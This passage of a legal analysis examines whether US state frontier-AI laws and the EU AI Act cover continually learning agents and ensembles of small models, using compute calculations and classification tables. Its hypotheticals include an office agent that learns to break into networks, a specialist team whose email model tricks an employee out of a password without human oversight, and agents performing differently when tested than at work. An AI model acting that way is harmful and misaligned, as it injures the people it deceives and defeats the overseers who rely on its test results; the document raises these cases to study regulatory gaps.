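It reaches 10^26 on day 200. The definition requires more than 10^26 operations, so the model crosses the threshold with its next update, on day 201. These figures count only the computation that updates the weights. If the operations used to answer customers also counted, as a self-play planner's games probably do, the model would cross sooner.

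The date an agent crosses the threshold is a poor guide to when it became dangerous. The office agent could already break into networks on day 60, about 20 weeks before it became a frontier model. An equally general agent that learned only new tax rules and customers' preferences would cross the threshold on the same day without becoming more dangerous.

More efficient learning also delays coverage. Suppose the agent learned the same skills through a built-in memory, at a tenth of the daily compute.

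| How the agent learns | Operations counted per day | Day the total reaches 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | 2 × 10^23 | 200 |
| Built-in memory, if its updates count as training | 2 × 10^22 | 2,000 |
| Built-in memory, if its updates do not count | 0 | never |
| Notes and tools outside the model | 0 | never |

The total never falls, even if the model forgets what it learned earlier. But a developer could go back to the release version on day 199 and retrain it on the most useful data collected so far. If that took 10^25 operations, the new branch's total would be 7 × 10^25, and the developer could argue that the abandoned branch was a different model. A regulator could answer that the abandoned branch helped produce the data, but the state definition has no rule on this.

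#### Whether intention brings the date forward

California's definition of a frontier developer may apply well before day 200. As signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies the term to a person who has started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that planned a year of daily updates would intend to use about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so a regulator could argue that it was a frontier developer from the start.

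The company could reply that it finished a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and had only provisional plans to improve it. The definition of a frontier model also uses the past tense, "was trained", so the company could be a frontier developer whose model was not yet a frontier model. The regulator's reading is better if the company has a firm plan, because "intends to use" is meant to apply the law before training ends, but it is weaker if the company decides each month whether to continue. The regulator's argument would be harder to make under the engrossed Illinois text, which defines a frontier developer without mentioning the computing power the developer intends to use.

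### When an update needs a new report

California and Illinois require a transparency report from a developer before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report lists the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

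This wording is hard to apply to the office agent on day 201. Its developer could say that the model is not new, because customers have used it for months, and that it is not a modified version of an existing frontier model, because the previous day's version was not a frontier model. On this reading, the agent would become a frontier model without a report. A regulator could answer that the developer makes a version available every day, and that the first one above the threshold is a new frontier model. The regulator's reading is more convincing, since the developer's would let a company avoid the first report whenever its model crosses the threshold gradually.

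After that first report, it is hard to decide how much change is substantial. One day's update adds only 0.2 percent to the training total, and no single update is likely to look substantial compared with the previous day's version. Suppose each update changes half a percent of the agent's answers on a fixed test and no answer ever changes back. After 90 days, about 36 percent of the answers would differ from those in the last report. It therefore makes more sense to compare each version with the one the developer last reported on.

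Neither state defines "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report, and must follow what they publish. A company that updates its model daily could therefore set a reasonable standard, such as any significant rise in its score on a test of hacking skill, or a standard that its updates would never meet. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish transparency reports but does not need a framework, so it does not have to publish a standard.

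The engrossed text of a bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a partial check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would examine whether the developer followed its framework, including its own standard for modifications, but could not replace a weak standard with a better one.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further by requiring a Commerce Department official, within 180 days of enactment, to set criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. But the bill's own definition concerns changes in how the developer deploys a model. Turning on continual learning would fit that definition. What the agent learned over the next 60 days might not, because the developer would still be deploying it the same way.

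#### Measuring how far a model has changed

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic way to compare versions. They suggest measuring changes in behavior directly, through either a model's capability profile or its answers to individual questions. The alternative is to use proxies such as the compute and data used in the modification.

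Direct measurement suits continual learning because it can detect gradual drift, but the result depends heavily on the choice of test. The code completer might change thousands of answers because programmers had adopted a new library. The office agent might answer 99 percent of questions exactly as before but have learned to break into computer networks. A comparison of all answers would flag the code completer instead of the agent. A profile with a separate score for hacking would identify the agent if the developer ran the test after release.

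### Learning through memory alone

An agent that learns only by writing notes does not change its weights, so writing them is probably not training in the statutory sense. It could still count as one of the "other material modifications". However, that phrase ends a list that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering only things similar to the items before it. Read that way, the phrase would cover only other ways of changing the weights. Even if writing notes did count, it would take little computation.

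The phrase "substantially modified version" has no such list. A regulator could reasonably argue that a frontier model with a year of accumulated notes and tools is a substantially modified version, because customers now use something with different abilities. The developer would reply that the model is the same and only the files around it have changed. This question matters only if the model is already a frontier model, so it would not arise for an agent that was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations before release and then learned only through notes.

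The built-in memory in a design like HOPE is closer to ordinary training. It consists of numbers that change as the model runs and affect later outputs, much as weights do. The statutes also require training to have adjusted those numbers, and a developer could argue that updating a memory during normal use is operation rather than training. The regulator could make a good case that it is training, because the memory changes through a learning rule and the changes last. If the software erased the memory after every conversation, the updates would be easier to classify as normal use.

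SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a wider definition. According to a State Assembly analysis, a "post-training modification" under the bill could change a model's capabilities by any means, including access to tools or data. That wording would cover the agent's notes, but it would also cover connecting the agent to a company's calendar. It would need a further test of whether a change is significant to avoid covering nearly every software update.

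### Who develops a model that learns from its users

If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer is responsible for its training even though customers supply the experience it learns from. A programmer who rejects a suggestion provides data but does not choose the reward, run the training or control the weights. The European Commission's guidelines similarly list control over the weights as a potentially important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service.

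Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer downloads a copy of the agent and the copy keeps learning on the customer's machines. Suppose one bank's copy learns at the same rate as before. After 200 days, the original developer has used 6 × 10^25 operations and the bank has used 4 × 10^25.

A regulator could argue that the bank's copy is a frontier model, because the state definition includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. But California defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, and neither company has used 10^26 operations. Read literally, California's definitions would make the copy a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report on it. A court could avoid this result by attributing the original compute to the bank, but the bank would then be subject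 to the law mainly because of another company's work.

*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the California bill, argued that the bill needed to be clearer about third-party modifications. The signed text counts the compute used for later modifications that "the developer applies". This helps an original developer that has no control over what the bank does, but it leaves the bank's own status under the law unclear.

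### The European lifecycle rule

Deciding when an updated model becomes a new one is simpler in the EU. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pretraining run and to include all later development by the provider, before and after release, so a model that receives two hundred daily updates is still one model. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

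The office agent exceeds 10^25 operations at release, so the EU presumes systemic risk from the first day. The duty to assess risk continuously would still apply on day 60, when the agent acquires its dangerous skill. A provider that had persuaded the Commission at release that its model did not pose systemic risk would have to notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision changed substantially. These duties suit continual learning much better than a single report at release, but they still depend on the provider testing for the right skill.

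A smaller model could cross the European threshold after release. One that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train and then used 2 × 10^22 a day to keep learning would reach 10^25 on day 200. The Commission tells providers of models below the threshold to monitor compute throughout the lifecycle and to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross it.

Recital 111 of the AI Act says that cumulative training compute includes compute used to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that learning after release does not count. The Commission's instruction to keep monitoring makes little sense on that reading. The two texts are compatible if each updated version has its own deployment, because the training for that version then happens before it is deployed. This argument is weaker for a model that changes continuously while it runs, without separate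 versions.

#### Changes by another company

The bank would be a "downstream modifier" in the EU, like a robot company that retrains another company's language model. Under the Commission's one-third rule, it would become the provider of the modified model once its own training took more than:

(6 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^25 operations

At 2 × 10^23 operations a day, the bank would reach this figure on day 100. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the bank would pass on day 17. The bank could therefore become responsible about 12 weeks sooner if the original provider kept its compute secret.

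These dates assume that the daily updates count as one modification. If each update counted separately, none would come close to the one-third threshold, and the bank could retrain the agent indefinitely without becoming a provider. The guidelines do not mention adding up a series of modifications, but doing so is the more sensible reading because the criterion is meant to identify models that have changed a lot, and many small updates can change a model as much as one large one.

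Once the bank becomes a provider, its documentation has to cover only its own modifications and their training data. But because it modified a model with systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the result also has high-impact capabilities, so the bank must notify the Commission and manage the risk. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

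The one-third criterion is still a poor test for dangerous skills. The bank's agent could learn to break into networks by day 60, when the bank had used only a fifth of the original compute, or it could learn through notes, without any retraining. In either case, a regulator could rely on the underlying test of significant change. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that the guidelines give little detail on what makes a change significant, and advises companies to consider carefully whether their work has produced a new model.

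### How the two systems are classified

The table shows both systems on day 201. The last column describes an office agent that has the same dangerous skill but learned only through notes and tools.

| Condition | Code completer | Agent, new weights | Agent, notes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: AI model | met | met | met |
| State: trained on a broad data set | met | met | met |
| State: designed for generality of output | not met | met | met |
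| State: adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | disputed | met | met |
| State: more than 10^26 operations | met | met | not met |
| **Frontier model under the state definition?** | **no** | **yes** | **no** |
| EU: more than 10^23 operations | met | met | met |
| EU: generates language, or images or video from text | met | met | met |
| EU: significant generality and a wide range of tasks | disputed | met | met |
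| **General-purpose AI model?** | **disputed** | **yes** | **yes** |
| **Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25?** | **only if general-purpose** | **yes** | **yes** |

The state definition correctly excludes the code completer because its developer designed it for one purpose. The code completer's status in the EU is less clear. It only suggests code, so it resembles the Commission's transcription model, but code can serve many different purposes. The developer might have to rebut a presumption of systemic risk, which would be mildly over-inclusive because the product only reduces how much programmers type.

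The two agents pose the same danger, but the state definition never covers the agent with notes. It covers the agent that learned through its weights only from day 201, 20 weeks after that agent learns to attack networks.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices and other high-risk products already deal with software that changes after they approve it. One solution is to approve a plan for future changes together with the original product.

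The EU adopted this approach in its rules for high-risk AI systems, which will apply from late 2027 or 2028. A provider must assess such a system before selling it and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

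CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research center that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, interprets this exemption as covering only learning that stays within the bounds of the original risk assessment. One of its examples is a hiring tool that a company periodically retrains on the past year's applications. The new data are of the same kind, but the tool's accuracy across demographic groups may shift, so even routine retraining can affect compliance.

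For medical devices, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans, which Congress explicitly authorized in 2022. In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned modifications, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

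A plan of this kind would suit the code completer. Its developer could specify the data, the frequency of updates and a maximum rate of insecure suggestions, then test every version against that limit. The developer would not need to write a report for each daily update. The plan would also provide a fixed baseline, so a long series of small changes would still be subject to review.

The office agent is a harder case because a plan describes expected changes, and nobody expected the agent to learn how to attack networks. If the plan instead allowed the agent to learn "any office skill", almost nothing it learned would fall outside the plan. CERRE identifies a related problem with general-purpose AI systems, which usually have no assessed baseline or single intended purpose to compare later versions with. It adds that an agent may start working in a high-risk area even if nobody deployed it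 for that purpose.

Approving each product separately can also miss problems that arise between products. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery. Two other systems use that estimate, one to advise on anesthetics and the other to monitor patients afterwards. An update to the first system follows the approved plan and makes the estimates more accurate. But the other two were tested with the old estimates, and the monitoring system's performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it. An agent that shares its notes with other agents could cause the same kind of problem.

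A plan for the office agent would work better if it limited what the agent may become able to do, rather than trying to list everything it may learn. Before release, the developer would choose tests for hacking, weapons assistance and evasion of control, and set a maximum score for each. The developer would run these tests on the whole system, including its notes and tools. A version that exceeded a limit would count as substantially modified, however little compute it had used. The draft EU guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, takes a similar approach to software updates. According to CERRE, the factors it considers include whether an update enables new attack scenarios.

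Testing every version of a model that changes daily would be expensive, and a capable agent might perform differently in a test than at work. The developer could run a short test each day and a full one each month. If the full test worked, a dangerous skill would go undetected for a few weeks at most. Copies that learn on customers' machines would need their own tests, which most customers have no experience running.

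A large developer could adopt such a plan under California's SB 53 as it stands. The company could put the tests and limits into its framework as its standard for a substantial modification, and the statute would then require it to comply with them. But the company would choose the limits itself, without the approval the FDA requires, and could revise them later by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

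## An ensemble of small models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that work together as one system. Frontier AI laws apply their compute thresholds to one model at a time, so a company could use well over 10^26 operations to train an ensemble without training any single model that exceeds the American threshold. A regulator therefore has to decide whether forty models running side by side count as one model, just as it has to decide whether an agent that keeps learning is still the same model it was last month.

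### Ways of combining models

A router reads each request and sends it to the model best suited to it. The router can be a small trained network or a list of rules, such as a rule that sends every tax question to a tax model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and one that reasons for longer, while users see a single product. The models behind a router keep separate weights, so a developer can replace one without retraining the others.

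Models can also check one another's answers or vote on them. Suppose three models each answer a certain kind of question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least two of them are right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With eleven such models, the majority is right about 92 percent of the time. Real ensembles usually gain less, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

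Merging turns several models into one by combining their weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start with a base model whose weights are θ₀ and fine-tune copies of it for different tasks, which gives weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on. They subtract the base from each copy to isolate what the fine-tuning changed, then add the changes to the base:

θ (merged) = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀) + …]

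The constant λ sets the strength of the changes. The merged model can often do all the tasks, though usually not quite as well as the specialists. The arithmetic takes almost no compute. The method rarely works on models that started from different bases, because their parameters don't correspond to one another.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model can then run without the large one. Its own training may take little compute, but it benefits from all the compute that went into the large one.

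A mixture-of-experts model sounds like a router with a group of specialists, but it is a single model. For each token, a small internal network selects a few blocks of parameters, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. The developer trains the selector and the experts together toward the same objective, and the experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about:

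6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

All of these operations count toward one model's total. If DeepSeek had trained separate models and connected them with a router, the same operations would have been split among several totals.

### How much the arrangement adds

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that links them, and applies it to a new grid. In January 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 72.9 percent for a system that Johan Land had built from existing models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.2. His program tried many approaches to each puzzle and chose among the answers. The best result for GPT-5.2 by itself was about 54 percent. Land's system cost more than twice as much per puzzle, so some of the gain came from extra computation. But he trained no new model, so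 the gain required no additional training compute.

The software around a single model can matter even more. A harness is the program that gives a model its inputs, carries out its actions and manages its memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports Astra's results on interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The same model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Astra isn't an ensemble, but its scores show how much ability can depend on software that no training threshold measures.

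Both of these results rely on very large models, so they provide little evidence of what small ones can do. The most striking result for a small model alone comes from Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). It drafts an answer, updates its internal state several times, uses that state to improve the answer, and repeats the cycle. It scored about 45 percent on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several large language models of the time. But it needs separate training for each type of puzzle and can't do anything else. Land's system, built on large models, scored about nine times as high on ARC-AGI-2.

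Small models can be very reliable together if someone divides the work well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for one move at a time and collected votes until one answer was far enough ahead, and it made every move correctly. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment shows that voting can prevent mistakes in a long task, but not that a group of small models can work out what to do.

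In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, NVIDIA researchers Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that small models will handle most tasks in AI agents, because agents spend most of their time on narrow, repetitive jobs such as filling in a form or calling a program. They say a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. After examining three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could take over 40 to 70 percent of the calls to large ones. These figures are estimates, not test results. They would still use a large model for open-ended conversation and reasoning, so most of the systems they describe combine small and large models.

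### Could general ability first appear in a group?

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers have focused too much on the possibility that one model will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks. They think AGI could first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills, which they call a "patchwork AGI". In one of their examples, agents produce a financial report that none of them could write alone, with one coordinating the work while others find documents, extract the figures and run the calculations.

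The argument is mainly economic. A frontier model is an expensive way to do a routine job, so businesses will prefer cheaper specialists where those are good enough. As agents learn to find and hire one another, the group will be able to do more even if no one trains a more capable model. Tests of individual agents could miss this change, so Tomašev and his colleagues propose controlled markets in which agents trade services, with identities, reputations, audits and human oversight.

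A sceptic can reply that the most impressive abilities still come from single large models. Land needed one such model, GPT-5.2, and another, Astra, achieved the high score. Voting among forty weak models also can't produce an idea that none of them produced. A company that wanted the best general system would therefore have good reason to train one large model, which existing thresholds would cover.

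That reply is strong against the idea that small models alone will soon match the frontier, for which there is little evidence. It is much weaker against mixed groups, because Land's result shows that a group built on large models can do more than its best member, and Tomašev and his colleagues don't require every agent to be small. Their argument also requires only that a group reach a dangerous ability before any single model does, and in some fields that ability may be well below the frontier.

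### A translation suite and a team of specialists

In the harmless version, a company offers forty models that each translate between English and one other language. A router identifies the language and passes the text to the right model.

The dangerous version is an office assistant made of forty small specialist models. Some write code, maintain computer networks or compose emails, while others handle law, accounting or chemistry. A coordinating program divides each job and passes work between them. No single model could break into a well-defended system, but together they can do it without human oversight, because the network model finds a way in, the coding model writes the attack, and the email model tricks an employee into giving up a password.

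The company might test each of the forty specialist models for hacking ability and truthfully report that all of them failed. Only a test of the whole ensemble would reveal the danger.

### Adding up the compute

Suppose the company trains each specialist from scratch with 4 × 10^24 operations. For the whole team, that comes to:

40 × (4 × 10^24) = 1.6 × 10^26

Alternatively, it trains one general base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and makes forty copies. It then trains each copy for its own job with another 10^24:

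(8 × 10^25) + 40 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^26

| | Trained separately | Built on a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Total for one specialist | 4 × 10^24 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| Total for the team | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Any single model above 10^26? | no | no |
| Any single model above 10^25? | no | yes |

Both teams took more than 10^26 operations to train, but no model in either team exceeds the American threshold. The shared base and every specialist built on it exceed the European threshold for systemic risk, while the separately trained specialists do not.

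A rule that added up a team's compute would have to count a shared base only once. Adding the forty totals of 8.1 × 10^25 would give 3.2 × 10^27, about 27 times the compute the company used. With the base counted once, the team would pass the American threshold when the company trained its 21st specialist.

Merging would change the result under the state definition. If the company merged the forty specialists built on the shared base, all 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have helped shape the new model's weights, so a regulator could reasonably say the merged model was "trained using" all of them. The company would then have created a frontier model through a short calculation, even if the merged model was less capable than the original ensemble.

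### Readings that might still cover the team

#### Forty networks as one "model"

California and New York define an AI model broadly, as a "machine-based system", and the team of specialists fits that definition at least as well as any one of its members. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. A regulator could add that the company sells the team under one name and that customers can't use the specialists separately.

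The developer's best answer is that the rest of the definition describes something that somebody trained. The statutes refer to "the original training run" and to weights that training adjusts. The company trained each of the forty networks, but it formed the team only by connecting them. The regulator's reading would also make it hard to say where a model ends. If two companies' products exchanged messages over the internet, they could become a single model with two developers, even though neither company had planned it.

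The developer's reading is stronger when the company trained the specialist models separately and they exchange only text. It is stronger still in Illinois, where Public Act 104-0538 defines artificial intelligence but not an AI model. A court there would probably begin with ordinary usage, in which "model" usually means one trained network.

The regulator could also argue from the shared base. The state definition counts "any subsequent fine-tuning" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". For every specialist, the preceding model is the same base, which the company fine-tuned forty times. Read literally, the wording could add all forty rounds of fine-tuning to each specialist's total, bringing each total to 1.2 × 10^26. But the definition concerns the compute that a particular model "was trained using", and the company did not use the accounting specialist's fine-tuning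 to make the chemistry specialist. The developer's reading is therefore more natural, though a court that gave more weight to the law's purpose could disagree.

#### Persons acting in concert

The Illinois act defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The New York State Senate's 2026 amendment uses the same words, but California's frontier-model chapter doesn't define "person". At first sight, the phrase looks like a rule against splitting up a project.

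The phrase combines developers, however, not models. If ten companies trained four specialists each, a regulator might treat them as one developer, but that developer still wouldn't have trained a frontier model. The phrase would matter if several companies worked on the same model. Suppose one company trained the shared base and a partner added 3 × 10^25 operations to a single copy, bringing that copy's total to 1.1 × 10^26. The two companies together could then be its frontier developer.

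Buying a model is probably not acting in concert with the seller. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a reading of the amended New York law by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. On that view, someone who connected forty rented models with a coordinating program would have no duties under the law, however capable the combined system was.

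#### Harm caused with other software

The statutes exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so the model's developer must consider combinations in which it does. If the office assistant's coordinator were a frontier model, the other specialists would be "other software", and planning the attack would surely be a material contribution.

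The rule limits which harms from a frontier model count, so it doesn't apply when every model in the ensemble is below the threshold.

New York's original law dealt with combinations more directly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer's safety protocol to describe tests of whether a frontier model could "be combined with other software" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law doesn't list such tests among the required contents of a developer's framework, but a developer could still include them under the general duty to assess catastrophic risk.

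#### General-purpose AI systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a category that seems to fit the team much better. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. But the Act's strictest requirements, the duties on systemic risk, apply to models. Recital 97, which the European Commission (2025) quoted in a consultation on its guidelines, says the notion of a general-purpose model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". A team can therefore be a general-purpose system without any of its members having to meet those requirements.

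The European Commission's examples show how much this separation can leave out. They treat both the transcription model and a model that generates speech from text as too narrow to be general-purpose. With a translation model between them, the two would make a voice interpreter, which poses little risk. But assessing the office assistant's specialists one at a time would also find that none of them is general-purpose, if each had a narrow job.

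The Commission might still reach a team below the threshold through its power to designate models, because the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the tools that a model has access to. If the coordinator is a general-purpose model, the Commission could argue that the other 39 specialists are its tools. The argument is promising but fails if the coordinator is an ordinary program or a model that can only assign tasks.

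The shared base is easier to classify. At 8 × 10^25 operations, it is well above the threshold for systemic risk. Under the lifecycle rule, the company couldn't avoid its duties by calling the forty specialists new products.

The result is less certain if another company makes the specialists. Under the one-third rule for modifiers, that company would become a provider if it used more than about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Each specialist takes only 10^24, but all forty together take 4 × 10^25, half of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the rule as applying to "the modification", in the singular. The company would have a good argument for counting the specialists separately, because forty different copies look more like separate modifications than two hundred daily updates to one model do.

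### Distillation and New York's original law

A developer could also make the team by distilling a frontier model into forty small ones. The state definition counts modifications to a preceding model, but a distilled model normally has its own parameters and its own training run, so the large model's compute probably doesn't count toward each small model's total.

New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, addressed this directly. Its definition of a frontier model had two branches:

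- an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model that a developer made by distilling a model of that kind, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million

The clause would not have covered cheap specialist models. By the European Commission's hardware method, 10^24 operations take about 560,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed, which costs about $1.7 million at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A distilled model would need roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to cost more than $5 million.

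More expensive specialists could also have fallen outside the original law, which defined knowledge distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to those of the larger one. A model distilled for chemistry might match the larger model in chemistry and fail at everything else. The definition more naturally refers to the models' abilities as a whole, so it seems to fit a compressed copy of a general model better than a group of specialists. A regulator could still argue that similarity within one field is enough.

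Under the original law, a company became a "large developer" once it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, added up across all of them. Forty distilled models at 4 × 10^24 operations each would have cost about $270 million on the same assumptions. But only spending on frontier models counted, so the rule couldn't have covered an ensemble whose models all fell outside the definition.

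In January 2026, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still predicted that the distillation clause would survive the changes Hochul had negotiated with legislators. But the amendment she signed on March 27 repealed the original article and replaced it with one that doesn't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the new definition omits both the distillation clause and the cost threshold.

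The EU's treatment of distillation is less clear. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines count the original model's compute as well as the compute used for distillation, so a small variant of a general-purpose model stays in the category. However, the Commission's rules for the cumulative total exclude the compute used to train the parent model, although they include the compute used to generate its answers if the developer keeps those answers private. The Commission's text is the better guide to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and most small distilled models would remain well below that threshold under its rules.

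### How the versions are classified

The last column treats the separately trained specialists as a single unit, to show what would follow if a court accepted the regulator's reading of "model".

| Condition | One translation model | One specialist, trained separately | One specialist, on the shared base | Whole team, trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State: AI model | met | met | met | disputed |
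| State: trained on a broad data set | met | disputed | met | met |
| State: designed for generality of output | not met | not met | disputed | met |
| State: adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | disputed | disputed | met | met |
| State: more than 10^26 operations | not met | not met | not met | met |
| **Frontier model under the state definition?** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **disputed** |
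| EU: more than 10^23 operations | met | met | met | met |
| EU: generates language, or images or video from text | met | met | met | met |
| EU: significant generality and a wide range of tasks | not met | disputed | met | met |
| **General-purpose AI model?** | **no** | **disputed** | **yes** | **probably not, because it is a system** |
| **Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25?** | **no** | **no** | **yes** | **probably not** |

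The specialists built on the shared base meet the EU's test of generality because their light additional training would probably leave most of the base's abilities intact. Their design is disputed under the state definition because the same company built the base for general use and the specialists for particular jobs.

Both laws correctly exclude the translation suite, and they would still exclude it if its compute were added up. Forty translation models at 4 × 10^24 operations each would total 1.6 × 10^26, but the suite only translates. A law could therefore count coordinated models together without covering every company that owns many models. It would still cover some harmless assistants made of many specialist models, but this would be no worse than covering a harmless language model of the same size and generality.

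The American state laws are clearly under-inclusive for the dangerous ensemble. Only the regulator's reading of "model" could cover it, and that reading is weak for networks that the company trained separately. EU law covers an ensemble built on a shared base but probably misses one made of separately trained networks, unless the Commission can designate one of those networks.

Companies are unlikely to split a frontier model into small ones merely to avoid publishing a safety framework, because they would probably lose much of its ability. The gap will matter more if small models become good enough that businesses prefer teams of them for ordinary commercial reasons. In its first yearly review of the definitions, due by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology could propose that "frontier model" include a set of models that a developer trains to work together. However, the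 Legislature told it to review only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "artificial intelligence model", the term on which the team's status depends.

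## The errors the five cases share

The table compares the harmless and dangerous versions of all five systems, with the deciding condition in brackets. "Covered" in the last column means the system is at least probably a general-purpose AI model. The systems that keep learning appear as they are on day 201.

| System | Version | State definition | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go player | harmless | not covered (one kind of output) | not covered (narrow tasks) |
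| General planner | dangerous | disputed (broad data, general output, compute) | covered (significant generality) |
| Warehouse arm | harmless | not covered (designed for one job) | not covered (narrow tasks) |
| Robot fleet, built on a language model | dangerous | covered (meets every condition) | covered (meets every condition) |
| Robot fleet, world model without language | dangerous | disputed (general output) | covered (significant generality) |
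| Theorem prover | harmless | not covered (designed for one purpose) | not covered (narrow tasks) |
| Flaw finder | dangerous | not covered (designed for one purpose) | disputed (range of tasks) |
| Code completer | harmless | not covered (designed for one purpose) | disputed (range of tasks) |
| Office agent, new weights | dangerous | covered (compute, from day 201) | covered (meets every condition) |
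| Office agent, notes only | dangerous | not covered (compute) | covered (meets every condition) |
| Translation suite | harmless | not covered (one kind of output) | not covered (narrow tasks) |
| Team of specialists, shared base | dangerous | disputed (whether the team is one model) | covered (generality of the base) |
| Team of specialists, trained separately | dangerous | disputed (whether the team is one model) | not covered (a system, not a model) |

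The state definition clearly covers only two of the eight dangerous systems, and both can write text. The EU test covers six. Neither law clearly covers any of the five harmless systems.

These counts understate how common over-inclusion is, because all five harmless systems are narrow tools, which both laws are good at excluding. A harmless system with general abilities would meet every condition, as the harmless language model did in the control test.

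### Why the definitions miss dangerous systems

The definitions rest on four assumptions that usually hold for a language model: the model is trained on a broad data set, its output is general, a single network produces that output, and the model's abilities come from training.

The data condition is the least harmful because it is never the only obstacle to covering a dangerous system, though whether the planner and the flaw finder meet it is disputed. It is still a poor guide to danger, because it concerns how a model learned and not what the model can do.

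The output condition causes two errors. The first concerns format, since a planner or a robot may do very general work without producing any words. The second concerns purpose. A developer that builds a system only to break into computers has not designed it "for generality of output", so the state definition excludes the flaw finder however dangerous it becomes.

The EU avoids the first error by making an exception for models that fail the indicative criterion but are still general. This exception is easy to overlook. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) presents the criterion as the definition. It mentions that specialised models above the threshold are excluded, but not that a general model without language can qualify. A robotics company that relied on such a summary would wrongly conclude that the rules could not apply to it.

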